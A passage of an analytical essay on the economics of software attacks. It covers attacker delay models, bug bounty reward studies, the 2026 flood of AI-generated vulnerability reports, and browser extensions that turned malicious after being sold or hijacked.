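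A later study of Firefox offers a cleaner comparison. In 2011, Mozilla began releasing a new version of the browser every six weeks, and the following year it added a slower edition that received little except security fixes. Clark, Collis and colleagues followed versions 5 to 20 in *Moving Targets* (2014). About 10% of the code changed with each version, but the new code contained only about 3% of the flaws found while that version was current, compared with the roughly 10% expected if new code were as easy to attack as old code. The six-week edition had 465 flaws, including all 420 in the slower one.

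This fits the idea of a learning period, but testers may instead have removed the easy flaws during the 18 weeks each version spent in development and public testing before its release. Three of the four people who conducted the Firefox study had also worked on the original one, and independent replications are hard to find.

### Old attacks that still pay

Criminals who have a working attack don't need a new one until the old one stops earning. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) turn this into a theory in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*. Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw that is present on a share θ of N computers. Owners install the fix at a rate λ, so the number still vulnerable after time t is

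N × θ × e^(−λt).

Each vulnerable computer earns him r. Keeping the old exploit working costs almost nothing, but building a new one has a fixed cost C. Let G be the number of extra computers the new exploit would open up, and let δ be his discount rate, which is high if he strongly prefers money now to money later. The best moment to add the new exploit is then

T* = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − G × δ/(λ + δ)],

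as long as the cost is high enough for the bracket to be at least 1. He waits longer if the new exploit is expensive. He moves sooner if each computer earns more, or if the exploit reaches many computers that the old one could not. A new flaw in software he can already break into adds nothing to G, so he leaves it alone the longest.

A simpler calculation shows why the attacker waits. Suppose his old exploit works on a million computers, a new one for the same computers costs $50,000, and each computer he regains is worth 20 cents. The new exploit would regain nothing on the first day and would cover its cost only after owners had fixed 250,000 computers. Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* that owners take a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers are known to exploit. If owners fix a constant share of the remaining computers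 each day, with that median, the new exploit would break even after about 36 days, and he might well wait longer to regain more computers. Slower patching keeps old exploits useful for longer, and patching has recently slowed by another measure. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days.

The model predicts that large-scale attackers will mostly use one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and go at least 100 days before switching exploits. Allodi and colleagues tested it on attacks that Symantec's security software recorded on more than a million computers over periods of up to three years. Their data set has 2.3 million entries, each describing a pair of successive attacks. They expected the second attack to use the same flaw most often, a flaw in a different version of the same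 program less often, and a different flaw in the same version least often.

Repeat attacks on the same flaw were the most common in every category of software. The rest of the predicted order held for browser plug-ins, but in server software the two kinds of new attack were about equally common, and in Internet Explorer their order was reversed. The researchers traced the reversal to two flaws in Internet Explorer 7. The exploit code for the second was essentially the code for the first with the parts rearranged and the variables renamed, so it took almost no work to make. That is consistent with a theory based on attackers' effort, although the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the exception. Old exploits stayed in use for a long time. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same ones.

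Allodi and colleagues' main regressions explain only about 10% of the variation in how many machines were attacked. With 2.3 million entries, even a tiny effect is statistically significant. Allodi and colleagues also mention other possible causes, such as a shortage of people able to write exploits or difficulty finding suppliers for the other parts of an attack. The records came from a single company's customers and can't show what any attacker was thinking.

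Exploits also arrived late in a Russian criminal market for attack tools, which Allodi (2018) observed for years and describes in *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*. Half of the exploits sold separately appeared there more than 75 days after the flaw became public. For exploit kits, which bundle several exploits for rent, the median was 294 days. Sellers typically replaced an exploit after about six months. The median price for renting a kit for three weeks was $400, which gave customers a strong reason not to develop their own tools.

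All of this concerns established software, where the attacker chooses between an old flaw and a new one. Extending it to a new product requires a small further inference. An attacker who earns a steady income from other programs has to give up time to study the new one, and he can put that off as long as the income lasts. Attackers are often slow to exploit even published flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, and about 61% of them had been public for more than a month.

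### Holding an attack back

An attack loses value once people notice it, because the maker can fix the flaw. An attacker who finds a flaw during a pilot must therefore choose between using it on a thousand people now and using it on many more later. If the number of users doubles every four weeks, waiting four weeks doubles the possible gain. Let q be the chance that he loses the attack in that time because someone else finds the flaw or the maker removes it. Waiting multiplies his expected gain by 2 × (1 − q), so he can expect to gain more by waiting if q is below 50%.

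The real chance of losing a secret flaw can be much lower than that. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, studied more than 200 exploits for flaws without a public fix. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years, and in a typical year outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile. At that rate, q would be below 0.5% over four weeks. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) reported that more than one party had found 12.7% of some 2,600 flaws, and as many as 21.9% in Android. These are not annual rates, but even much higher annual rates would leave q far below 50%.

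Pilots favour a patient attacker less than these figures suggest. The code changes quickly, so a developer may remove the flaw by accident while rewriting a feature, and the maker's own testers are still looking for flaws. The product may never grow. The attacker may also need money now or fear that a rival will strike first.

There is little direct evidence that attackers wait for a product to grow, partly because a successful wait leaves few traces. When the attack comes, the company can see when it started but usually not how long the attacker had been ready. Ablon and Bogart show that skilled people keep working exploits for years, but those people may be saving them for a few important targets, in which case the product's total number of users hardly matters. Allodi cites a study of flaws that attackers exploited before they became public. Attackers used two of the flaws in millions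 of attacks and a third in about 20,000 attacks, but used the rest only a few dozen times each. They may have been holding back, or they may have wanted only a few dozen victims. The closest cases are probably browser extensions that stayed harmless for years and became malicious after their user numbers had grown.

### What the delay means for a growing product

A delay of 110 days matters little if a product stays the same size, but if its number of users doubles every four weeks, it grows about fifteenfold in that time. If it has 10 million users today, the attackers now causing incidents may have started work when it had about 660,000. Today's incidents would then reflect the interest it attracted at that size.

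Because of the same delay, a product can grow far past its attack threshold before anyone attacks. In the earlier example, an attack breaks even at 250,000 users and compromises 1% of them. If attackers start work when the product reaches that size and need 110 days, it will have about 3.8 million users when they are ready. The first attack will then compromise 38,000 users instead of 2,500. During those 110 days, the company would see its number of users grow fifteenfold without an incident, and it might easily take this as a reason to continue.

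The result is very sensitive to the length of the delay and the speed of the rollout. The table shows how many times larger the product is at the end of the delay than at the start.

| Delay | Users double every 4 weeks | Users double every 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 30 days | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 110 days | 15 | 2.5 |
| 180 days | 86 | 4.4 |

The 110-day figure comes from the honeymoon study, which measured the time from a release to its first public flaw. Nobody has measured how long the first attack takes to arrive once a product becomes profitable to attack, and that delay could be quite different. An attacker who expected the growth in the example could also start early, when the product had about 16,000 users, and be ready when it reached 250,000. A company that announces its rollout schedule makes this easier.

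### Faster attacks in 2025 and 2026

The honeymoon data predate 2009, and AI has since made it much easier to find flaws and write exploits. On 30 September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation.

How much faster attacks have become depends on the measure. According to VulnCheck, the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, reports that the median time from publication to being added to the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 to 5.0 days. VulnCheck's median is much longer, probably in part because it includes many old flaws, 55 of which had been public for more than four years. The mean time to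 exploit measured by the investigations firm Mandiant was 63 days in 2018 and has since become negative, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The mean can be negative because some attackers exploit flaws before a fix exists.

The indicators are mixed. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports that 23.4% of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's count were under attack by the day they were published, down from 28.9% in 2025. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month, roughly as many as before, although many more were published. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had produced more than 23,000 findings, of which 126 had become published flaws and one had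 been exploited. So far, AI seems to have increased the supply of known flaws much more than the number that criminals use, as the work-averse model would predict for criminals whose old attacks still pay.

*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), published by the investment firm a16z, describes a case that shows how fast an attacker can now be. On 31 August 2026, a single operator used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program used by schools and offices. Starting from an empty workspace, the agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had been public for four days, and broke into a first victim in less than four hours. The next morning, they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The campaign eventually compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries, using a cheap model that anyone could download. By comparison, the exploits in Ablon and Bogart's data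 took a median of 22 days to develop after someone found the flaw.

Most of these figures are measured from the day a flaw becomes public, whereas the honeymoon starts with the product's release. Faster exploitation of published flaws therefore doesn't prove that attackers find the first flaw in a new product sooner. But the two tasks take overlapping skills, and an AI agent that can read a program's code in an afternoon should need less time to become familiar with it. If the delay shrank from 110 days to 30, a product that doubles every four weeks would grow about twofold during it instead of fifteenfold, and its incident record would be much more up to date. The shorter delay would help only once the product was worth attacking.

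AI may also make it riskier to hold an attack back. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found an unpublished flaw when given little more than a rough idea of what it concerned. If secret flaws become that easy to rediscover, q will rise. If it exceeds 50% every four weeks, an attacker would do better to strike at once, even if the product was still doubling.

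## How many flaws appear as testers and rewards increase

Bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report security flaws, leave much better records than criminal attacks do. Criminals don't publish how many hours they spend on a product or how many flaws they find, but a company running a bounty knows what it offered and who reported what and when. It can also change the reward while the product stays much the same. Bounty data can therefore show how discoveries respond to effort and reward, at least among people willing to report what they find.

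### From report to payment

Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* explains how Chrome's bug bounty works. A bounty hunter sends a report with numbered steps for reproducing the flaw and a small file that triggers it. Security engineers check that the flaw is real and judge how serious it is. After developers fix it, a panel decides on the reward. A hunter who is already enrolled in Google's payment system gets the money within a week or two. Most reports become public 14 weeks after the fix.

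Google pays only for the first usable report of a flaw, and pays nothing if its own automated tests find the flaw within 48 hours of the report. Bounty hunters so have good reason to report quickly, whereas a criminal may gain by waiting for the product to grow. Google does not reward hunters who report through a broker. It accepts that brokers and underground markets may pay more, but it offers public credit and the knowledge that nobody will use the flaw against people such as dissidents. With few exceptions, the bounty covers any code that has reached even a fraction of Chrome's users, so flaws in a feature still in a pilot would usually qualify.

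### Google's reward increase of July 2024

In July 2024, Google made the first substantial change since 2013 to the rewards in its main bounty programme, which covers sites such as google.com and youtube.com. The top reward rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least important systems stayed about the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's internal records to study what happened after the change.

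The data cover the 18 months before the increase and the six months from July to December 2024. Wang and colleagues removed duplicates and anything found through special grants or events, which left 957 distinct flaws from 487 hunters. The monthly averages account for only about 927 of these, but a gap of that size should not affect the conclusions. For comparison, the researchers used 367 flaws from 199 hunters in two Google programmes whose posted rewards had not changed, one for abuse of Google's services and the other for its open-source software.

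The number of flaws rose 37%, from 35.4 to 48.3 a month, while the average payment per flaw rose 177%, from $1,507 to $4,175. Dividing 37% by 177% gives an elasticity of 0.206 (95% interval 0.088 to 0.451), which is the percentage change in the number of flaws for each 1% change in payment. On this estimate, doubling the average payment would increase the number of flaws by only about a fifth.

Two of the statistical tests support a real increase. The monthly averages differ by 12.9 flaws, with an interval from 3.9 to 22.0, and a difference this large would arise less than 1% of the time if the underlying rate had not changed. A Chow test, which checks whether separate straight lines before and after July fit the data better than a single line, also indicates a change. But neither test can distinguish the effect of the rewards from that of anything else that differed between the two periods.

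The stricter tests check for a break at July 2024 itself. One estimates a sudden jump of 10 flaws a month, but the interval runs from −8 to 28, so the true jump could easily be zero. The other, for a change in the monthly trend, is equally inconclusive. Both tests may miss a real effect, because hunters can take months to find a serious flaw.

Other parts of the data also cast doubt on the overall increase. Flaws in the comparison programmes rose 11%, which could be due to chance. If the main programme would have grown by 11% anyway, the rewards account for about nine extra flaws a month instead of 13. Google also launched a separate programme for its Cloud products in October 2024, with its own announcement. The main analysis includes that programme, and without Cloud flaws the total no longer rises. Publicity for the Cloud programme could explain this, as could a large grant in December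 that drew some of the best hunters away from the main programme.

The average payment also depends on which flaws people report, so it does not measure price alone either. In the comparison programmes, it rose 76% even though the posted rewards had not changed. Some of the 177% rise in the main programme probably came from a shift towards more valuable flaws. If so, the price rose less than 177%, and hunters' response to it was stronger than the estimate of 0.206.

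### Six flaws, then twenty

The results are very different for the most valuable flaws. Google uses overlapping categories: "Tier 0" for systems where a flaw could have global impact, "severity" for how much harm the attack itself could do, and "high merit" for reports of exceptional quality.

| Flaws | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
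| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Tier 0 | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

Hunters found about six Tier 0 flaws in 18 months and then 20 in the next six months, a rise from 0.33 to 3.33 a month. These counts are small but enough to show that the rate changed. At a constant rate, six or seven of the 26 flaws should have come in the last six months, and the chance of 20 or more would be about one in 24 million. That calculation treats the flaws as independent, which probably overstates the evidence, since a hunter who discovers a new kind of mistake may report several examples of it.

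The counts are much weaker evidence of the size of the change. The rate rose tenfold, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 4 to 30. The elasticity is even less certain. With the same payments, it would have been 4.6 if hunters had found nine flaws in the first 18 months instead of six, and 15 if they had found three.

The predicted number of flaws also depends on the formula. An elasticity of 7.24 and a 900% increase in flaws imply that the average Tier 0 payment rose about 124%, to 2.24 times its earlier level. If the number of flaws instead grows as a fixed power of the reward, that power is 2.85, because 2.24 to the power 2.85 is about 10. For a further 10% increase in rewards, the elasticity predicts 72% more flaws and the fixed power predicts 31% more, although both are based on the same 26 flaws.

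For Tier 0, the test for a sudden jump in July 2024 estimates 2.3 extra flaws a month. If there were no real jump, the chance of seeing one this large would be 2.8%. Wang and colleagues consider this the closest they come to causal evidence. But they ran the same test on all three high-value categories, and only Tier 0 met the usual 5% standard. With three independent tests, the chance that at least one would meet it by luck is 14%. At least 12 of the 18 months before July 2024 also had no Tier 0 flaws, so there was little to fit a trend line to.

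Google revised the categories in its reward table when it raised the rewards, so some of the increase could come from reviewers classifying flaws differently. High-merit reports don't depend on those categories, and they rose from about 27 in 18 months to 28 in six months. Both kinds of flaw also increased when Cloud flaws were left out, and neither increased significantly in the comparison programmes. The higher rewards probably brought in more high-value flaws, though the 7.24 figure is unsuitable for forecasting.

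The increase may not have lasted. Tier 0 and high-merit flaws seemed to taper off in late 2025, possibly because hunters had already found the easier ones. The total kept growing, but by then other companies had raised their rewards and AI tools had become popular, so Wang and colleagues don't attribute the later figures to Google's change.

### Who found the additional flaws

The number of new hunters joining each month stayed about the same after rewards increased, but a small group of the newcomers found far more flaws in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. None of this group had come from Google's other programmes. They may have been more skilled than earlier newcomers, worked harder because the pay was better, or moved from other companies' bounties, and the data can't separate these explanations.

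Hunters who had taken part before July 2024 also accounted for much of the increase in high-value flaws found. They seem to have moved their effort from less rewarding targets. Tier 2, which covers Google's ordinary applications, fell from about 29% of flaws to 14%, and from roughly ten flaws a month to seven. A higher payoff for one target can therefore draw skilled people away from other targets without much change in the total work.

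Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing two kinds of hunter. Professionals treat the work as a major source of income and look for flaws where it pays. Incidental hunters, who are the majority, find flaws during ordinary use or as a hobby and report them, and beyond a certain point more money makes little difference to them. A small pilot with a modest bounty would probably attract mainly incidental hunters, so it would reveal little about what a skilled person with a strong reason to look would find.

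### Twenty testers and two thousand

Adding testers is another way to increase effort. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many organisations. They found that the number of flaws in a programme rises as the number of testers to the power 1.10. By that relation, 2,000 testers would find 158 times as many flaws as 20 testers (100 to the power 1.10). If the 20 found 11 flaws, the 2,000 would find about 1,700, or 58% more per tester.

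That is hard to believe for a single product. A product has a limited number of flaws, so as more people search it, they should increasingly find the same ones. The exponent comes from comparing different programmes, not from adding hunters to one programme. A large company with a lot of old code and generous rewards will attract many hunters and have many flaws, so both numbers would be high even if extra hunters contributed little. The data also consist of published rewards, so they appear to leave out anyone who searched and found nothing. If every hunter in the data found at least one flaw, more hunters will almost automatically mean more flaws.

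The number of flaws that appear can differ greatly even when the flaws themselves stay the same. In an invented example, a product has ten easy flaws, 100 moderate ones and 1,000 hard ones, and the testers work independently.

| Type of flaw | Number in product | Chance that one tester finds a given flaw | Found by 20 testers | Found by 2,000 testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 10% | 8.8 | 10 |
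| Moderate | 100 | 0.1% | 2.0 | 86 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.2 | 20 |
| Total | 1,110 | | 11 | 116 |

In this example, a hundred times as many testers find about 11 times as many flaws. The 20 testers find nearly all the easy flaws and almost none of the others. If the company fixes what they report, its pilot will then show few problems, even though about 98 moderate flaws remain for a larger group of attackers to find.

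Returns can diminish even faster. Maillart and colleagues mention a long-established rule in software testing that the rate of discovery falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the amount of testing so far. The total number of flaws found then grows with the logarithm of t, so every doubling of effort adds the same number of new flaws, and the effort needed to find each additional flaw grows exponentially. Böhme and Falk (2020) describe this exponential growth in *Fuzzing*, a study of programs that search for flaws by trying huge numbers of inputs. Doubling the number of machines lets such a program find the same flaws in half the time, but finding linearly more new flaws in the same time takes exponentially more machines. If 20 testers found 11 flaws and each doubling added two, 2,000 testers would find only about 24.

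If 20 testers find 11 flaws, the forecast for 2,000 testers could be 24, 116 or 1,700. Automated testing may be a poor guide to how many flaws people would find, because copies of one program search in much the same way, while people have different skills. This favours a forecast above 24, but to estimate how far above, a company would need to add testers to the same product and record what each one found.

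### Why each tester soon runs dry

Maillart and colleagues also found that, within one programme, the frequency of a hunter's k-th flaw falls as k to the power −1.85, while the hunter's total reward by that point rises as k to the power 1.40. Their measure of expected payoff, the product of the two, falls as k to the power −0.45, so at the tenth flaw it is about a third of what it was at the first. Across all programmes together, the expected payoff rises slightly, so hunters do better by moving to other programmes than by searching one product ever more deeply.

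Testers do seem to move on to new programmes. For each new programme launched in a given month, existing programmes received about 1.2 fewer reports each. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with a limited number of skilled testers choosing the best opportunity. A company may therefore find far fewer flaws by keeping the same 20 testers for a year than by replacing them every few months.

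The rate of discovery across a whole programme falls more slowly, as time to the power −0.40. At that rate, a programme would find about a fifth as many flaws in its 52nd week as in its first, and the first 13 weeks would produce 44% of the year's total. Programmes varied a lot. Twitter's found flaws at a nearly constant rate, while discoveries in the Russian social network VKontakte's programme peaked months after its launch.

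This early burst is the opposite of the honeymoon period, in which a new release often goes months without a publicly reported flaw. When a bounty opens, many people already looking for work hear about it and can start at once. Many of the products had also been in use for years before their bounty began, so easy flaws may have built up. A decline in reports is ambiguous, like a quiet pilot, because the flaws may be running out or the hunters may have gone elsewhere.

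### Do bounty hunters find what attackers use?

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) compares the flaws that people report with the flaws that attackers exploit. It covers 25,358 valid reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 for Firefox. Outsiders made 12,221 of the Chromium reports and 1,837 of the Firefox reports. Attackers were known to have exploited only 37 of the Chromium flaws and 18 of the Firefox flaws.

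The exploited flaws were more serious on average than those reported by outsiders. In Chromium, 71% of exploited flaws were of high severity, compared with 45% of those outsiders reported. In Firefox, 63% were critical, compared with 26%. Every exploited Chromium flaw affected the stable release, the version ordinary people use, compared with 79% of the flaws outsiders reported. This is to be expected if attackers prefer targets with more users.

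The technical mistakes behind exploited flaws and those behind outsiders' reports look more alike. Errors in handling memory buffers were the most common type among exploited flaws in both browsers, and the most or second most common among outsiders' reports. One exception is the Firefox component XPConnect, which had more exploited flaws than any other component but was rare in outsiders' reports. Firefox had only 18 exploited flaws, so XPConnect's lead could be the work of one or two attackers.

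The comparison is between types of flaw, so it doesn't show how many of the exploited flaws a bounty hunter would have found. It is also biased, because flaws that hunters report and the company fixes before anyone attacks never enter the exploited group. That group therefore contains a disproportionate number of flaws that hunters missed or found too late. The two groups could look different even if hunters and criminals searched in the same way, and a successful bounty might increase the difference.

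Another indication is how often a second hunter finds the same flaw. In Chromium, this happened to 8.6% of flaws in stable releases and 4.3% of those in development releases, whose users are mostly testers and bounty hunters. In Firefox, the figures were 9.3% for stable releases and 12.4% for development releases. Low overlap suggests that one group of searchers can easily miss what another finds. But these rates may understate the true overlap, because bounty programs don't usually pay for duplicates and nobody can rediscover a flaw once it is fixed.

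The number of people looking for flaws may matter most for a pilot. In Chromium, 1,297 different outsiders reported flaws in stable releases, compared with 198 in development releases. For Firefox, the numbers were 413 and 285. Atefi and colleagues found no evidence that either browser's bounty paid more for flaws in stable releases. Faster repairs may explain some of the gap in Chromium, since developers fixed flaws in development releases in an average of 12 days, compared with 81 days for stable ones. But bounty hunters also seem to give less attention to versions that few people use, so a company can't assume that a bounty will make up for the lack of attackers in its pilot.

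### How far hunters can stand in for criminals

If a company pays $10,000 for a flaw, a bounty hunter earns the same amount whether the product has a thousand users or a billion. A company can therefore use bounties to attract skilled attention to a product that is far below its attack threshold. Hunters' skills also overlap with those of criminals, since both have to find a flaw and show that it works.

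After that, the hunter writes a report, while the criminal has to reach victims, avoid detection and turn access into money. A hunter may spend weeks on a flaw that no criminal could profit from, and a criminal may ignore an impressive flaw because an old one still works. A criminal may also profit from a dull trick that would earn little or no bounty. Wang and colleagues add that exploit brokers offer far more than bounty programs, often by orders of magnitude, but only for a narrow selection of flaws.

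Bounty data are best at showing that skilled people respond to payoff, though unevenly. A company can't use them to predict how much more attention it will attract as it grows. Suppose it goes from 1,000 users to 10 million and the value of an attack rises 10,000-fold. If the count of all flaws found in Google's main programme is modelled as a power of the average payment, the exponent is about 0.31, and a 10,000-fold increase in payoff would bring 17 times as many discoveries. The Tier 0 exponent of 2.85 would bring about 250 billion times as many, which is absurd. Google's average payments rose less than threefold, and the response to that rise can't be extrapolated to one thousands of times larger. The response to growth may also start with a jump at the attack threshold, which no bounty would show.

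### The flood of AI-generated reports in 2026

The Google study ended in 2024, before AI tools for finding and reporting flaws were widespread. These tools have since made plausible reports so easy to write that some programmes can't keep up. In March 2026, Google warned of a massive surge in AI-generated reports that included imaginary and trivial flaws (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). On 1 October, its open-source bounty programme stopped accepting reports of product flaws until 2027, though it still accepts reports about the supply chain. Google said "the vast majority" of the automated submissions were not valid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*).

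The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in widely used open-source software, also paused new submissions. SecurityWeek attributes this to an influx of AI-assisted research, while Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* attributes it to an overwhelming number of AI-generated reports. This difference matters because reports of real flaws can overwhelm a programme just as false reports can. Google, for example, has used AI to find and fix hundreds of real flaws in Chrome, according to its *Stronger with every update* (2026).

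Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million* reports that Google's revised Android and Chrome bounties now favour the kinds of flaw that automated tools struggle to detect. The top reward, $1.5 million, is for a lasting takeover of a Pixel phone's security chip that needs no action by the user. Many Chrome rewards fell, although a complete attack on the browser still earns up to $250,000. Security Affairs reports that Google now prefers short reports with little more than a way to reproduce the flaw, which reviewers can check faster than a long explanation. SecurityWeek says Google expects its total payments for 2026 to exceed the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025.

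These changes make bounty counts much harder to interpret. Suppose a programme used to receive 1,000 reports a year, of which 10% were valid, and its reviewers confirmed all 100 flaws. It now receives 10,000 reports a year, of which 2% are valid, so the number of real flaws reported has doubled to 200. But if the reviewers have time to check only 2,000 reports, chosen at random, they will confirm about 40 flaws, 60% fewer than before.

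Even a carefully confirmed count of flaws no longer measures effort as it once did. A bug hunter with an AI agent may find in an afternoon what used to take a month, so the same number of flaws may now reflect far less human work. The company's own AI may find flaws first and leave fewer for outsiders, which would lower the count while the product was becoming safer. Because Google changed its rewards while these tools were spreading, a simple before-and-after comparison for 2026 could not separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of the tools.

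Anyone repeating the 2024 study would also have trouble finding a comparison group, since the suspended open-source programme was one of the two that Wang and colleagues used. That programme's count of newly reported product flaws should fall to zero for the last three months of 2026 because Google has stopped accepting the reports.

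## How browser extensions turned harmful after they grew

Some browser extensions were harmless for years, gained thousands or millions of users, and then began to spy on them or steal from them. Extensions are small programs that add features to a web browser, and they range from wallpapers and grammar checkers to AI agents such as Claude for Chrome. They give a closer view of criminals than bug bounties, which show what people find when a company invites them to look. This view is possible because stores publish how many people use each extension and researchers keep archives of old versions.

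In most of these cases, whoever controlled the extension sent its users a harmful update, so nobody had to find a flaw in the extension.

### What an extension can do

A developer lists the permissions an extension needs in a file called the manifest. Some permissions cover browser functions, such as downloads or browsing history, while others name the websites where the extension may read and change pages. Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass (2026), in *Two Heads are Better Than One*, add that extensions can intercept and alter network traffic. A grammar checker that works on every site has to read what its users type, so a dishonest owner could use the same access to read their private messages.

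Users approve these permissions when they install the extension. The browser later fetches new versions of the extension's code automatically. According to CyberDefenders' *Browser Extensions*, the original access usually lasts as long as the extension does, and almost nobody narrows it.

The Chrome Web Store, the largest extension store, counts an extension's users as the browsers that have it installed and have contacted the update servers in the past seven days (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024, *What is in the Chrome Web Store*). An attacker can therefore use the published figure to estimate how many browsers a harmful update could reach in a week.

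### Why users are worth buying

An attacker who starts from nothing has to persuade people to install his extension. If he takes over an existing one, he gets all its users at once and can target each of them with almost no effort.

If an attacker buys the extension, the price per user works like the cost per target in the attack threshold. With the earlier figures of a $50,000 fixed cost and 20 cents earned per user, a price of 5 cents per user puts the threshold at about 333,000 users. If he reuses the malware in 20 extensions, each has to recover only a twentieth of the fixed cost, and the threshold falls to about 17,000 users per extension.

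The 5-cent figure is invented because sale prices are seldom public. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the original developer of an extension that later turned malicious had an account on ExtensionHub, a marketplace for extensions, and had tried to sell a web domain for $2,500. The asking price for a domain is little help in estimating what an extension would sell for.

How risk grows with an extension's size depends partly on how sellers set prices. If they charge in proportion to users, a larger extension isn't necessarily a better bargain, and size mainly helps the buyer cover his fixed cost. Extensions below a certain size would then not be worth buying, but risk would not rise steadily above that size. A thief who breaks into a developer's account pays nothing for the users, so he has a stronger reason to look for the largest extension he can get.

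### Sale to a new owner

QuickLens, an extension for searching the screen with Google Lens, had about 7,000 users and a Featured badge from the Chrome store. Its developer offered it for sale shortly after launch, according to Briefly's *Chrome Extension Turns Malicious After Ownership Transfer*, and the listed owner changed on 1 February 2026. TechRepublic's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Deliver Malware, Steal Crypto Wallets* dates the malicious update to 17 February. On every page users visited, the update removed the security headers that websites send to limit what scripts can do. It also stole data from cryptocurrency wallets.

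The best documented case of 2026 is a campaign called Superior, which the security company Socket described on 27 August. *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, 2026) reports 18 harmful extensions for Chrome and one for Microsoft's Edge. According to CyberInsider, the attackers built 14 of the 19 themselves and acquired the other five from legitimate developers. One of the five, "Enable Right Click & Copy", had around 70,000 users on Chrome when the malicious code arrived, and its Edge version had about 10,000.

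The new versions kept a connection open to the attackers' servers, which could send further code at any time. Socket found 16 malicious modules in one extension. One emptied cryptocurrency wallets, another copied what people typed into password and email fields, and others used fake pages to collect wallet recovery phrases. Google removed the Chrome version, but the Edge version was still distributing malware when Socket published its report. Smith cautions in *Superior* that the 80,000 users were potential victims and that nobody has confirmed how many lost anything.

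A test of the early version of QuickLens or Enable Right Click & Copy would have correctly found nothing wrong. The security company LayerX examined the history of several extensions that had changed hands and found that each behaved well until shortly after the transfer. The earlier versions contained none of the code that later let attackers control the extensions remotely. For QuickLens, the clearest warning was the sale listing, which a tester looking only at the software would have missed.

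### Theft of the developer's account

In December 2024, attackers published a harmful version of an extension made by the security company Cyberhaven. According to Browser.lol's summary of the company's own analysis, the attackers emailed an employee a false warning that the extension had violated the store's policies. The employee followed the link to Google's real sign-in window and approved an app that belonged to the attackers. Two-factor sign-in didn't help, because the employee really had signed in and the approval gave the attackers the right to publish. Every browser that updated the extension in the next 25 hours received the harmful version.

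The user count overstates the reach of such a short attack, since it includes any browser that checked for updates in the past week. But 25 hours is long enough to reach most people who use their browser every day. Red Canary, another security company, lists the Cyberhaven case alongside a similar compromise at Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency wallet. Red Canary considers extensions ideal for this kind of attack because they combine broad permissions with automatic updates.

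A test of the company could have revealed the risk of account theft, although testing the early code would not have revealed it either. A red team could send the staff a similar email and see whether one person's mistake is enough to publish a new version. The result would be as informative with 1,000 users as with a million, because the weakness is in the publishing procedure. Account theft is therefore unusual among the routes to a takeover, in that a company can study it properly during a pilot.

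### A change after years of good behaviour

In the third route, the attacker owns the extension from the start, so no takeover is needed. In December 2025, the security company Koi described a group it called ShadyPanda. Five of the group's extensions had operated normally since 2018, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users*. In mid-2024, an update made them download and run new instructions every hour. They recorded every website their users visited and sent out the encrypted browsing history. Google had featured and verified one of the five, Clean Master.

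These five extensions had about 300,000 users, or 7% of the 4.3 million in the headlines. The other 4 million came from five different Edge extensions by the same publisher, including WeTab, which had 3 million. Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda's Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025) describes the Edge extensions as a parallel spyware operation. The larger figure shows how far spyware can spread in a store, but only the first five extensions are good evidence that harmless extensions turned harmful after they had grown.

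It is also uncertain whether anyone planned this in 2018. Tuval Admoni of Koi described the group as patiently "building trust, accumulating users, and striking through silent updates", but in the same sentence, quoted by Information Age, he said that it "learned" to do this over seven years. An owner who began with ordinary software and later found that spying paid better would have left much the same record.

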